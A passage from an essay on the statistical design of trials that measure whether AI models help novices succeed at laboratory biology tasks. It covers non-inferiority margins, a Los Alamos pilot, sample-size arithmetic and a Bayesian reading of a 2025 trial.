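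Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set the margin, because researchers have an incentive to publish a clear result. The case for this is stronger with AI developers, who also have a product to sell. Until such a party exists, researchers who have no margin can report the confidence interval and let readers apply their own margins.

### Studies that describe instead of test

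Some researchers think this approach is wrong for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted the same harmless three-day task. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. One of the five without AI completed the task at the first attempt, compared with three of the five with AI. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A final laboratory check confirmed the product for two people without AI and three with it.

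The first-attempt difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −16 to +73, so the pilot could not establish uplift or rule it out. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference. But the pilot also revealed a problem that a count of successes would have missed. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The researchers concluded that detailed advice about equipment is a likely point of failure, and that a developer might limit misuse by having models refuse to give it.

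Anyone designing a large trial should want this information first. The researchers also recommend dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. In the 2025 trial, participants could not try to produce a virus until they had grown cells, so the results for the later task came from fewer people. Independent segments would avoid this reduction and provide a score for each person.

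Their advice on sample size is less convincing. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the group with AI should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1 percent, the group would need about 100 people. They reason that the study should be able to detect a 1 percent success rate. But at that rate, 100 people have a 37 percent chance of producing no successes. The group would need 299 people for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, as the rule of three implies.

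### When no trial is large or fast enough

The most serious objection to margins is that nobody knows where to set them. Drug regulators had the same problem and settled it by judgement, as with the FDA's practice of preserving half of a drug's effect. But they could observe how many patients had strokes, whereas the margin for biological attacks has to come from a chain of estimates.

Suppose analysts think that, without AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. If AI doubles attackers' chance of success and changes nothing else, it adds another 100. A government that would accept no more than 10 additional expected deaths needs a margin of 1.1 on the risk ratio. With a base rate of 6.6 percent, a trial using that margin needs about 26,700 people per group and would cost about $660 million at the 2025 trial's cost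 per person. Companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single trials of diabetes drugs, but no one could put more than 50,000 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work.

Toxicologists dealt with a similar limit by using high doses. The nearest equivalent in an AI study is an easier task. If half the control group succeeds, ruling out a 10 percent relative increase in the success rate takes about 1,900 people per group. Applying the result to harder tasks depends on assumptions, as extrapolating from high doses does. If a real attack required success at five such tasks in a row, the tasks were independent, and AI raised the chance of success at each by 10 percent, the overall chance would rise by 61 percent.

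Time is the other constraint. Paskov and colleagues point out that a careful study of a long task can take months or years, and the model and even the research question may change in the meantime. Waiting also keeps a new model from people who would use it for medicine or defensive research. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can cause harm too, through false confidence or needlessly burdensome rules.

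The FDA's 2008 policy for diabetes drugs required companies to meet a loose limit before approval and a tighter one afterwards. An AI developer could adopt a similar compromise by ruling out a tripling of the success rate before release, with about 200 people per group, and a 1.5-fold increase later. It would keep strict safeguards in place until it met the tighter limit. If people can download the model, the developer would have to meet the tighter limit before release, because it cannot add safeguards to copies it no longer controls.

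The objection still holds for the most extreme risks, where no affordable trial will ever show that a model is safe enough. A developer would then have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of the model's safeguards. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can definitively assess safety, and they advise combining several kinds of study with forecasts and scenario analysis.

### Probabilities and costs instead of a pass mark

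A Bayesian analysis avoids the choice between passing and failing, because it gives a probability for each possible effect instead.

The 2025 trial had 5 successes among 76 people without AI and 4 among 77 with it. If AI makes no difference, the success rate that best fits these data is 5.9 percent in both groups. If AI doubles the success rate, the best-fitting rates are 3.9 percent without AI and 7.8 percent with it. At these rates, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate.

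Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of 72 percent, while someone who had thought a doubling four times as likely as no effect should still consider it about one and a half times as likely. A trial with 500 people per group and a success rate of 6.6 percent in both would favour no effect over a doubling by about 60 to 1.

These two hypotheses leave out every other possible effect. The next table instead starts from beliefs that cover the full range of risk ratios and shows how the 2025 trial changes the probability that AI at least doubles success.

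| Belief before the trial | Chance of at least a doubling, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio probably near 2 (95% range 0.75 to 5.3) | 50% | 19% |
| All success rates equally likely in each group | 25% | 7% |
| Ratio probably near 1 (95% range 0.38 to 2.7) | 8% | 2% |

Turning a probability into a decision requires comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that leaving a model without safeguards when it doubles attackers' success would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance of a doubling is above 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. Before the trial, all three people in the table would have added them. Afterwards, only the person who had expected no effect would remove them.

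This approach suits AI well in some respects. It uses whatever evidence a small trial provides, can include results from other studies, and makes the consequences of each mistake explicit. It also shows when a trial is worth funding, since a study that could not change anyone's decision has little practical value.

Its weakness is that the answer depends on the starting beliefs, and a developer could choose optimistic ones. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to persuade a sceptic, here someone who initially expects a doubling. The 2025 trial leaves that person at 19 percent, far above the threshold. If a trial with 500 people per group found equal success rates, the figure would fall below 1 percent, and all three people would reach the same decision.
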